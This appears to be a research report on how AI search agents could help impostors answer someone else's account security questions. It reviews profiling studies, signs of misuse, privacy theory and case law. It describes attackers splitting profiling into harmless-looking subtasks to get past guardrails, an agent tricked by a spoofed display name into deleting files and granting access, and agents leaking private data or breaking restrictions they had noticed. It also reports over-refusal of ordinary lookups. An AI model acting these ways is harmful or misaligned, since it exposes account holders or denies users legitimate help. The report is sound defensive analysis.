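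On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent appears to have identified nine of the scientists, gave two answers that seemed to be wrong, and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand because nobody had published the true identities.

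An attacker who already knows Nora's name needs to find her forum account, which is the reverse of naming an anonymous writer. Lermen and colleagues also developed a method for matching large collections of profiles, which the attacker could use. A model summarises each profile, software finds the most similar summaries, and a model compares the best candidates. At 99% precision, the method found 45% of the true matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn accounts, while an older technique found 0.1%.

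Lermen and colleagues point out that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people who use pseudonyms. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to stay anonymous and probably writes less cautiously. The researchers expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over to other users better than the success rate, because a careful attacker can abstain when the evidence is weak.

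### Refusals depend on how the request is made

In tests by Chen and colleagues, some models refused to build a profile of a private person when they couldn't search. Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro each refused 70%, GPT-4o refused 10%, and DeepSeek V3 never refused. When the researchers used chat products with search, none refused, with or without extended reasoning.

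Search may not be the only reason for this change. The researchers sent requests without search through the companies' programming interfaces and requests with search through the public web apps, which may have had different instructions. A model without search also has less information about an unknown person, so it may decline because it lacks information as well as to protect privacy.

How often Gemini 2.5 Pro refused depended heavily on the setting. Google's deep-research product, which uses this model for long investigations, refused all 30 requests, while the same model refused only one in 30 inside IcebergExplorer. The agent breaks the investigation into small jobs, such as rating a search result or extracting facts from a page, and each job looks like routine text processing. This is a form of decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that look harmless on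 their own.

Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap with a guardrail, a standing instruction not to help profile private individuals or infer sensitive details about them. They tested it on four models at four stages of the agent's work, and it blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the remaining one, where GPT-4o drew conclusions from several sources, it stopped only 7% of attempts. Individuals could also try to protect themselves by planting misleading text on their own web pages, but this worked in at most 0.23% of cases.

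A similar instruction worked much better when Wen and Li gave models the whole task openly. On a sample of 143 interviews, it cut the average rate of correct identification from 75% to 22%. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer identified anyone correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate hardly changed. The instruction probably worked better than the earlier guardrail partly because the models were newer and partly because the prompts made the user's aim clear.

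However, in 58% of the responses that didn't name anyone, the model still described the person's occupation, institution or other distinguishing details. In 37%, it had already retrieved the name during its search. Withholding the name does little to protect the answer to a security question, because the attacker already has Nora's name and wants the kind of details that the models still gave.

Some models are stricter even without a special instruction. *ToolSmith* (2026), which describes a system for building search agents, reports that GPT-5 refused to answer some questions about real people, such as where a researcher worked, even when the answer was widely available. As a result, GPT-5 scored lower than much smaller models on some tests. Such refusals would stop a few attackers, but they would also stop people who want to find out which university a colleague works at.

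### How far these results apply to identity checks

Most of the people in these studies were easy to research. Chen and colleagues chose conference authors for their main test because academics have detailed public records, and they describe the result as close to a worst case. Wen and Li used people who had introduced themselves on a public forum. An agent would have much less to find about someone who rarely appears online.

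The accuracy figures also don't measure the chance of passing a check. An accuracy of 93% means that 93% of the facts an agent returns are correct, but the agent may often fail to find the fact the verifier asks for. Suppose an agent looks for the primary schools of 100 people, finds an answer for 40 and gets 37 right. Its accuracy is about 93%, but an attacker who relied on it would pass only 37 of the 100 checks. None of these studies reports how many of a real set of security questions an agent could answer correctly.

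Most of the facts that IcebergExplorer found would not have answered an identity check question. The largest groups were professional accomplishments, such as publications and awards, and links to online profiles. In three more relevant categories, averaged across the models tested, the agent was right about 90% of the time on past and present schools and employers, 87% on current and former locations, and 94% on relatives and other contacts. Chen and colleagues don't break these categories down, so we can't infer from the agent's success with universities how it would do with primary schools, which many adults attended before schools had websites. The agent found almost nothing about the subjects' finances, so a question about an old loan would have been much harder to answer.

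Namesakes make a real attack harder. The agent started with an affiliation as well as a name, which helps to tell two people called Nora Field apart. An attacker with a list of stolen email addresses may have only a name and perhaps a town. Wen and Li examined cases where the right person appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else. In 82% of them, it named a specific wrong person. An attacker who makes this mistake would enter another Nora's school and use up an attempt.

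An attacker can avoid some wrong identifications by asking the model how confident it is. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest configurations with search, between 18% and 45% of the names the models proposed were right. Among the names the models had marked as high-confidence, between 89% and 97% were right. This helps little if the attacker is after one person, but an attacker with thousands of targets can skip the doubtful cases.

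There is little other evidence about how often such tools invent facts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only one OSINT system for which anyone had measured this from start to finish. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers couldn't reproduce. The field also has no shared test for comparing systems.

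Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and later models are considerably better at related tasks. In the sample of interviews that Wen and Li used to test defences, GPT-4.1 Mini with search identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. The sample included only people whom at least one model had already identified, so these figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate the risk to a random person. Across all 822 interviews, the five best configurations each identified about 48% of the people.

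The models mainly had trouble finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, they identified that person 91% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. For Nora, much therefore depends on whether a page names her school and whether the search tool finds it.

Two of those five configurations used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An attacker can run such a model on his own computers, where no company's instructions or monitoring apply. Better judgement in a hosted chatbot would protect Nora from someone who asks that chatbot the question, but not from someone who runs his own search agent.

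## Signs that a question comes from someone else's identity check

A hosted chatbot can protect Nora only if something in the conversation suggests why the user wants to know about her school. The strength of such a sign can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of misuse that shows the sign divided by the share of innocent requests that show it. A sign that appears in 60% of misuse and 3% of innocent requests has a likelihood ratio of 20. Nobody appears to have measured these ratios for identity checks, so the strengths in the table are judgements. The second column separates evidence that somebody is going through a check from evidence that the check is someone else's.

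| Sign | What it suggests | Strength | Innocent request that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock security question about a named person | A check | Weak | A family historian asks for a maiden name |
| Verifier's wording pasted in | A check | Strong | An owner is recovering her own account |
| Required answer format | A check | Weak | Someone is filling in a spreadsheet |
| Request for another answer because the first failed | A check | Moderate | Someone is doing a quiz |
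| Countdown or few attempts left | A check | Strong | An owner has locked herself out |
| Live call with the person asking | A check | Moderate | A carer is on the phone to a bank |
| Question about someone other than the user | Someone else's check | Weak | Almost any question about a person |
| User claims to be the subject but contradicts himself | Someone else's check | Moderate | A daughter is typing for her mother |
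| Recovery page for an account that isn't the user's | Both | Strong | A carer or executor has permission |
| User says he needs to pass as the subject | Both | Very strong | A security tester has the subject's consent |

Other signs, such as one account asking about dozens of strangers, appear only across many conversations.

### The form of the question

"Which primary school did Nora attend?" is a typical security question, but people ask where others went to school for all sorts of reasons. Text pasted from a recovery page is much better evidence because it contains details that people rarely write themselves, such as an instruction to enter the answer exactly as it was at sign-up, or a partly hidden email address. An attacker who rewords the question may still leave "your first school" next to another person's name.

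A required format is harder to interpret. A user who wants the school's name without "Primary School" after it may be filling in a recovery form or tidying a list. If he then says the answer didn't work and asks for another, something outside the conversation is checking the answers. It could be a quiz, but that is unlikely when the questions are about Nora Field.

The sign is different for personal challenge questions, such as the mother's question about the family holiday. A user who asks a model to suggest what happened on his own holiday is asking for something he ought to remember. This is moderate evidence at most, because he may just have a poor memory or want an assistant to search his own photographs.

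Research on real conversations suggests that wording often isn't enough to show whether a question comes from someone else's identity check. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched 1.7 million English prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found 14,727 about digital security and privacy. In a sample of 450, they classed 31 (6.9%) as harmful or offensive, and nine of the 31 targeted individuals. One user wanted to gather information about a contact without the contact's knowledge. The researchers concluded that attackers and defenders write similar requests in borderline cases, leaving a model "little surface signal" to tell them apart.

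Kim and colleagues sampled equally from nine topics and excluded conversations already flagged as toxic, so the 6.9% is not a base rate for misuse. They also looked for prompts that mention security or require knowledge of it, so their search would have missed a bare question about Nora's school.

### A mismatch between the user and the subject

A mismatch between the user and the person the question is about distinguishes an attacker from an owner who has forgotten her answer, but a model often knows very little about its user. The name on a chat account may be a nickname or belong to whoever pays for the family's subscription, and an attacker can write "I" while posing as the owner.

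In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an attacker adopted the display name of an agent's owner and messaged the agent in a new private channel. The agent judged from the name and the tone of the messages that the attacker was its owner, then deleted files and gave him administrative access. When someone changed their display name within a single channel, the agent noticed because it tracked user IDs, which don't change. A display name is therefore poor evidence that the user is the subject of the identity check.

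Contradictions can be more useful. A user may say he is locked out of his own account and later call the owner "she", or ask for the date of birth of the person he claims to be. However, models can miss even an obvious conflict. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested shop-assistant agents on 93 tasks in which a simulated customer's email address matched an account but the name was clearly different. The agents had instructions to check that the email address, name and postcode agreed before revealing or changing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 pointed out the conflict and protected the account in 73% of tasks, GPT-5.1 in 51% and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 12%.

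Those agents were verifying identities themselves, with written rules and a customer record to check against. A chatbot that receives a question about Nora normally has neither, so it would probably notice fewer mismatches than the same model did in the shop.

### Timing

A user who mentions a countdown, one remaining attempt or someone waiting on the line is probably facing an identity check. But the account's real owner is under the same pressure after failing twice, and may sound more anxious than a thief.

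*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, allows for this difficulty in its customer-support tasks. One caller uses VIP status and urgency to press for a refund without verification, and another claims that a manager authorised an email address change. The third is a genuine customer who completes verification and asks for a refund. An agent that refused every refund would pass the first test but fail the third.

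Timing is strongest as evidence when the user also needs to answer a personal challenge question. Suppose a user writes that a woman on the phone has just asked about the family holiday and that he needs a believable answer immediately. There are few innocent explanations for this, because her real son would either remember the holiday or admit that he didn't.

### What an agent can see

An agent working in a browser may be able to see the account recovery page, including the name or partly hidden address on the account. If the user is logged in as one person and tells the agent to recover an account in another name, the agent has evidence that the page is an identity check and that the account belongs to someone else. A chatbot would learn this only if the user mentioned it.

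The agent also has to act on what it sees. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 harmless-looking requests in simulated workplaces. Every user has a legitimate aim, and the harm comes from how the agent carries out the request. For example, a manager asks for a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent puts the reason in a calendar that the whole company can read. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an agent recognises a hidden malicious purpose.

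The results are still relevant to how agents respond when they encounter a warning sign. Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. Agents fail less often in everyday work than these figures suggest, because the researchers kept only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed.

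Li and colleagues also examined one unsafe attempt for each task a model had failed. In half of GPT-6 Astra's cases, and in 41% to 44% of the other models', the agent found an explicit restriction and then broke it. An agent might similarly read Nora's name on a recovery page and still fill in her school.

### Innocent requests that show the same signs

The most common innocent case is probably a user recovering their own account. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of how well models give privacy and security advice, lists lockouts and hacked accounts as common subjects of account questions, and notes that the account typically belongs to the user. About a sixth of the security prompts that Kim and colleagues found were about accounts and logins. Owners usually want help with the recovery process, but Google's data showed how often people forget their answers, so some will ask a model to help them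 remember. Nora might paste in the whole page and ask which of her two schools she probably entered eight years ago.

A user who is caring for a relative looks almost the same as an attacker, because both are trying to get into someone else's account and may have a bank on the phone. In *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*, Foong, Zakaria and colleagues (2025) surveyed 657 adults and found that 49% had ever helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. About 10% of all respondents had helped without formal access and knew the owner's username and password, and about 7% had used an account when the owner wasn't there.

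The owners most often needed help because the technology was unfamiliar or difficult, so a genuine carer may have no illness to mention. The survey by Foong and colleagues covered people's whole lives, so far fewer would be helping in any given week.

*Beyond the Unofficial Proxy* (2025), a UK study, found that people close to older adults mostly help them with banking through unofficial means, such as shared login details. In *Password sharing is common for older adults*, researchers who surveyed 42 Canadians argue that carers shouldn't have to impersonate the people they look after just to pay bills. A daughter with her mother's permission may therefore write as if she were her mother, and contradict herself just as an attacker would.

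There seem to be no comparable figures for the other innocent cases. Family historians ask for maiden names, birthplaces and old addresses, which are also common answers to security questions. But they usually want these details for many relatives, most of them dead, along with dates and sources. An attacker typically wants one fact about a living person and has no use for a source. The difference is less clear when a family historian is tracing a living cousin.

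An executor may need a dead person's former addresses, employers and accounts. Banks normally ask executors for documents such as a death certificate, so an executor rarely needs to answer the dead person's security questions. But if the family wants to open the person's email or photo account, the executor may face the same recovery page that a thief would.

Journalists almost always ask about other people, often on deadline. A reporter checking where a politician went to school wants an answer she can publish and will probably ask for its source.

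Fraud investigators are harder to distinguish from attackers. An investigator may paste in a bank's security questions and ask how easily a stranger could have found a customer's answers. She is usually studying a past attack, so she has no countdown. An attacker can easily claim to be an investigator, though.

### How often a suspicion would be right

Innocent requests matter so much because they probably far outnumber misuse. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot for a fact about someone's life, and 1 in 1,000 is trying to pass another person's identity check. A detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent requests. The numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would be a good one.

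It flags 90 of the 100 attackers and 999 of the 99,900 innocent users, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are right.

A second sign can raise the probability of misuse considerably. Suppose it appears in 60% of misuse and 3% of innocent requests, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the two signs are independent within each group, the second is equally common whether or not the first is present. Seeing both then multiplies the odds of misuse by 20, from 90:999 to 1,800:999, which is a probability of about 64%.

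| Requests | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Flagged, with an independent second sign | 54 | 30 | 64% |
| Flagged, with a related second sign | 54 | 300 | 15% |

However, a system that requires both signs misses 46 of the 100 attackers. The improvement also depends on the guess about how common misuse is. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, about 0.9% of the detector's flags would be right, and requiring the independent second sign would raise this only to 15%.

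Signs are rarely independent, because one situation tends to produce several of them. Suppose the detector flags wording pasted from a recovery page, and the second sign is a countdown. Countdowns may be rare among innocent requests in general, but most innocent people who paste in a recovery page are locked out of their own accounts, and many of them will mention a countdown too. If 30% do, the countdown's likelihood ratio among flagged requests falls from 20 to 2, and only 15% of the people who show both signs are attackers, as in the last row.

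Pasted wording and a countdown both suggest that a check is under way, so seeing both adds little to seeing one. Evidence that the account belongs to someone else would add more, because it would rule out people locked out of their own accounts. It wouldn't rule out carers, who also answer checks on someone else's account. A designer who multiplies likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent will therefore be too confident, and many of the people wrongly suspected will be helping a relative.

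### How well models notice an impersonator

Many detectors judge a conversation only once it is complete. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026), which deals with scams by text message, acknowledges that its own models have this limit and that real-time detection would have to work incrementally. Two other 2026 tests did follow impersonators as the conversation unfolded, but in both the model was protecting the person the impersonator wanted to deceive. The chatbot in Nora's case is helping the impersonator.

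For *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams and 60 legitimate. In a quarter of the scams, the contact had a false identity or no authority to act for the landlord. Five models read each conversation in up to five stages. At each stage, the model chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop, and identified which part of the deal was suspicious. The researchers counted every choice except "continue" as an intervention. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the intervention rate in scams divided by the rate in legitimate conversations.

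| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in legitimate conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | None |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 58 |

Llama intervened more often in legitimate conversations than in scams, so an intervention from it was evidence against a scam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very well, and always intervened before the scammer asked for documents or money. But if it performed equally well where 1 request in 1,000 was misuse, only about 5% of its interventions would be correct. That estimate is rough because it depends on a false alarm rate of 1.7%, which is a single legitimate conversation out of 60. All five models are behind current ones.

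Models didn't always intervene for the right reason. In 60 of the scams, the contact used genuine details of a property but had no control over it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 51 of these but correctly identified the problem at its first intervention in only 16. A model faces a similar difficulty with someone who knows a great deal about Nora but has no right to her account. Models also didn't always act on a problem they recognised. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-mini the complete conversations, it correctly identified 31 of the 60 cases of false identity or authority, but chose to continue in all of them.

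The other test, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), used agents that could spend money and open password managers. In its 320 tasks in Chinese and English, an impersonator played by GPT-5.4 messaged a user's agent to try to get money or sensitive information. On the Chinese tasks, the attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against the small model Qwen3-8B, with nine other models in between. On the English tasks, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

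The agents rarely investigated. On the Chinese tasks, no model checked even a third of the claims it could have. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent couldn't contact anyone who could confirm the story, and a chatbot answering a question about Nora is normally in that position.

On average, the models first identified the attack after about 38 rounds of conversation. The delay was probably shorter when they did notice, because He and colleagues counted unrecognised attacks as taking the maximum number of rounds. Some agents also resisted attacks without recognising them. With an added safety instruction, GPT-5.4 gave way in only 0.6% of the Chinese attacks, although its average recognition time hardly changed. It also refused 55% of legitimate requests from genuine contacts, compared with 45% without the instruction.

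Both tests are probably easier than Nora's case. In the tests, the scammer eventually asks for money, documents or a password, so the harmful step is visible in the conversation. In Nora's case, that step happens on a recovery page the chatbot can't see. Her attacker may need only one reply, which leaves no time for a pattern to develop. A warning counts as a success in the housing test, but it wouldn't help Nora because only her attacker would read it.

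## Judging whether the answer should reach this user

A model that correctly suspects an identity check must still decide whether this user should have the answer. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, suits this decision because it applies to the movement of a fact from one person to another, which can be proper in some cases and not in others. The model's designers can't simply list certain facts as secret, because people have many good reasons to ask about schools and maiden names.

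### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argues that people care most about whether information flows appropriately, and rejects the many accounts that equate privacy with secrecy or with a person's control over information about herself. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, had already used this idea to argue that public surveillance violates a right to privacy. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, quotes her claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". As an example, he says it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about his physical condition but not about his salary.

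In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes it on and the recipient gets it, each in a role such as doctor, teacher or friend. The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the most familiar one, but information can also move in confidence, by sale, under a legal requirement or on the condition that both sides share information with each other.

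Changing one parameter can turn a proper flow of information into a breach. A worshipper may properly confess to a priest, but the priest breaks the norm if he repeats the confession to a third party.

Under the theory, established norms are presumed justified unless there is good reason to reject them. To judge a practice that breaks a norm or has no clear precedent, Nissenbaum considers the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, benefits more than the individual patient, because people who fear that their doctor will talk may lie or stay away, and then medicine works less well for everyone.

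### One maiden name, three requests

Suppose Nora Field's mother was born Ruth Calder, and three people ask a chatbot for Ruth's maiden name. One is a family historian researching the Calders, another is Nora, and the third is a stranger on the website of Nora's bank, which has just asked him for the name as a security question.

| Parameter | Family historian | Nora | Stranger at Nora's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
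| Subject | Nora and Ruth | Nora and Ruth | Nora and Ruth |
| Information type | Maiden name | Maiden name | Maiden name |
| Sender | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot |
| Recipient | Researcher | The subject herself | Impostor |
| Transmission principle | Anyone may consult old family records | People may learn about their own families | The answer must come from Nora's own knowledge |

The first three rows are identical, so a rule based only on the type of fact would treat all three people alike. The historian's request follows the long-standing practice of looking up marriages in registers and newspapers. Nora is asking about her own mother.

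In the third case, the name passes from the chatbot to the stranger and then from the stranger to the bank. The bank's transmission principle, which it probably never states, is that the person answering must already know the answer. Otherwise, a correct answer isn't evidence of identity. By supplying the name, the chatbot helps the stranger break that principle, even if the name is also in a public register.

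The purpose of the check, which is to tell the bank's customers from anyone else, leads to the same judgement. The check can't do this if strangers can get the answers on demand. Customers who know this may protect themselves by giving false answers, as some of Google's users did.

Nora's own request is harder to judge if she is trying to answer the bank's question herself and has forgotten the answer. Taken literally, the bank's principle rules out helping her too. But the check exists to let Nora in, and nobody loses anything if she succeeds, so giving her the answer seems acceptable. However, the stranger can also claim to be Nora, or to have her consent, and the chatbot usually can't verify either claim.

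The chatbot's own role is also unsettled. Librarians, private investigators and personal assistants all look things up for other people, but they follow different norms, and a chatbot can resemble any of them within a single day. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no good precedent. In such cases, she would map the flow of information and then directly consider the interests, values and purposes involved.

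### If the fact is already public

Nissenbaum has long argued against the view she sums up as "public is public". On that view, a chatbot does no harm by repeating Ruth's maiden name if anyone can already read it in a wedding notice, an obituary or an online family tree.

Her method is to compare the parameters before and after a change. When a court puts its paper records online, the documents stay the same, but people who would never have visited the courthouse can now read them. A street camera shows only what any passer-by could see, but passers-by can normally see who is watching them, and with a camera they can't. Shoppers can look into each other's trolleys, but that doesn't mean a data broker may collect the contents of them all.

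Another reply concerns aggregation, which means combining separate facts to learn a new one. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark reveals much alone, but anyone who hears both knows the guest is a murderer. In the 1980s, US agencies did something similar when they used computers to match lists of welfare recipients against lists of federal employees to find fraud.

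An agent could find Ruth's maiden name in the same way. A wedding notice gives the bride's name as Ruth Calder, and a birthday post shows that Ruth Field is Nora's mother. Neither page gives the maiden name of Nora's mother, so an agent that combines them produces a fact that nobody published. The profiling experiments showed that agents do this well.

However, the aggregation reply fails if a family tree states the whole fact on one page, because the chatbot then combines nothing and the stranger could have found the page himself. That leaves the bank's transmission principle and the argument that models make such lookups easy enough to repeat against thousands of people. The objection is therefore a good reason to answer the family historian and most bare questions about old family records. It matters little once the conversation shows that the user is trying to pass an identity check at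 Nora's bank, because the harm then comes from using the name as proof of identity.

### If people disagree about the norm or the purpose is hidden

Designers can use contextual integrity to compare an information flow with a norm, but they have to get the norm from somewhere, and people disagree about what it should be. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged messages that AI agents had written on someone's behalf. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

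Nissenbaum also concedes that a norm may be established only because it suits the powerful. She hopes that a careful evaluation would expose this.

Neither problem is serious in the central case. Almost everyone, including banks and their customers, would agree that a stranger shouldn't get help to pass as Nora. People are more likely to disagree about relatives. For example, some couples consider each other's security answers shared, but their banks may not.

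The hidden purpose is a bigger problem. If a user asks only for Ruth Field's maiden name, the request leaves out the recipient's role and the transmission principle, the two parameters that separate the historian from the stranger. Nissenbaum insists that all five parameters need values. She cites survey experiments in which people interpreted incomplete descriptions of an information flow differently, presumably because they filled the gaps with their own assumptions. A chatbot that treats its user as a historian is also filling a gap with an assumption.

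Her colleague Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient will use the information, and she is increasingly persuaded. A use parameter would describe the bank case more directly, but the chatbot would know no more about the stranger's plans. The theory is useful here because it shows which missing facts would change the verdict. Once the user pastes in the bank's form, the chatbot has evidence about both missing parameters and should judge his request again, even if he has changed nothing else.

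### What the law expects of people who look things up

Courts have faced the problem of clients who hide their purpose from human investigators. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (2003) concerned an online information broker. In July 1999, Liam Youens paid Docusearch $20 for the date of birth of Amy Boyer, who lived in the same state. The broker sent him birth dates for several women of that name, but not hers, so he supplied her home address to improve the search. Over the following weeks he bought her Social Security number for $45, an address search for $30 and her place of work for $109.

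A subcontractor phoned Boyer to find out where she worked, and lied about who was calling and why. The subcontractor had no contact with Youens and didn't know why he wanted the information. In October, Youens drove to Boyer's workplace and killed her and then himself.

Boyer's mother sued for wrongful death and invasion of privacy, among other claims. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire referred the unsettled questions of state law to the New Hampshire Supreme Court. Private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from criminals, but the Supreme Court applied an exception for people whose own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime. It held that, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of selling personal information, a broker must take reasonable care when disclosing such information to a client,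 especially when the broker "does not know the client or the client's purpose".

Docusearch had the duty even though it knew nothing of its client's plans, because its ignorance was a reason to be more careful.

The court also treated the broker's duty of care, which covered personal information in general, as separate from whether a fact is private. It held that a work address the public can readily observe isn't private, so obtaining it can't support a claim for intrusion, though obtaining a Social Security number might. According to Information Today, the court described pretext calling as "the use of deception and trickery to obtain a person's private information". An investigator who sells a work address obtained by pretext calling may be liable to the person deceived under the state's consumer-protection law.

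*Remsburg* is a useful comparison for chatbot providers, but it doesn't settle what the law requires of them. It binds only New Hampshire courts and concerns a business that sold information about named people, one order at a time. The court defined a duty without deciding whether Docusearch had breached it. A chatbot provider answers a far wider range of questions, mostly unrelated to private individuals, so reasonable care would probably require less of it for each answer. But Youens placed a series of orders about one woman, and a provider could notice a similar series of requests in a user's conversations.

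According to common summaries, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial privacy law from 1999, also bans obtaining bank customers' information by pretence. Such a ban most obviously covers the impostor who deceives the bank. Whether it could also cover someone who unknowingly supplied the maiden name would depend on its exact wording and on what that person knew.

### How well models apply the norms

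Researchers published several tests of contextual integrity in 2026, most of them about agents that handle their user's own data. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests, such as sending a manager a status update, along with the user's calendar, messages and to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios listed facts the message had to include and facts it had to leave out. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, AgentCIScope, with 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail and Slack. Tamber and colleagues tested models on 200 scenarios that people had annotated.

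*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) pairs an appropriate and an inappropriate way of sharing each photograph. For example, a photographer may properly send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer screening job applicants.

The table gives the lowest and highest leak rates in each test without any special privacy instruction. The rates from Goel and Gurevych count only runs in which the agent attempted the task, and those from Wang and Zhang count only leaked images.

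| Test | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and Gurevych | 14.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Guo and colleagues | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Tamber and colleagues | 23.3% (GPT-5.5) | 74.6% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Wang and Zhang | 56.9% (GPT-5) | 91.6% (Qwen3-VL-30B) |

These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The first three groups of researchers deliberately kept scenarios in which some model had already leaked. The rates are better for comparing models within a test, though the order can change from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked least in the first test, but in the third it leaked in 34.1% of cases, more than GPT-5.5.

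AgentCIScope, from October 2026, covers the newest models. Leak rates depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and in 43.6% in OpenClaw, an alternative. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in OpenClaw and in 45.0% with OpenAI's development kit. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by between 4 and 19 percentage points, so one run without a leak doesn't show that a model will protect the same fact the next time.

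The type of fact may matter most for identity checks. Averaged across the 12 combinations of model and software, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were more careful with facts that look sensitive in any setting. Most answers to security questions, such as a favourite food or a pet's name, don't look sensitive on their own and become sensitive only because a verifier relies on them.

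Models can also recognise a norm and then break it. When Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5 whether it would be appropriate for an agent that was about to act to share an image, it answered correctly about 90% of the time. When it had to complete the task itself, it leaked the image in 56.9% of the cases where sharing was inappropriate. GPT-4o judged 88.5% of the cases correctly but leaked 90.4% of the images it should have withheld. Both models are old, but designers should be wary of evaluating a model only by asking it what it ought to do.

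Instructions based on the theory can narrow this gap. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything. Average leakage among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages containing everything they needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A general privacy instruction from Tamber and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5%. Just telling a model to reason before acting was less dependable. In one of Wang and Zhang's experiments, it cut Mistral Large 3's image leak rate from 82.1% to 8.6%, but the model then shared only 13.4% of the images it should have shared.

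All these results concern a different problem from Nora's. In the tests, the user is normally entitled to the information, and the agent's mistake is passing it to somebody else. At Nora's bank, the user is the wrong recipient, and the chatbot has to look up a stranger's information before disclosing it. A model could therefore pass every test and still give the impostor Ruth's maiden name. The instruction to name the recipient might also help here, since it would reveal that the recipient's identity is unknown, but nobody seems to have tried it on such lookups.

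### How ordinary training can weaken this ability

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that harmless examples can make the model worse at judging what to share. They wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply, the assistant asked for permission before looking in the user's emails or files. In the other, it looked without asking, which was appropriate for the job.

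PrivacyLens tests whether a model chooses the appropriate disclosure in unrelated situations. Models that learned from the second version lost an average of 70.2% in accuracy on this test, relative to the original models, while those that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%. The first group probably learned a general habit of using whatever information was available.

Real training data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Training on empathetic conversations or customer support records reduced accuracy by 17% to 24%, while school mathematics problems made almost no difference. Scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the drop in accuracy. Removing the 10% of empathetic conversations that reduced accuracy most cut GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy from 24.3% to 14.9%.

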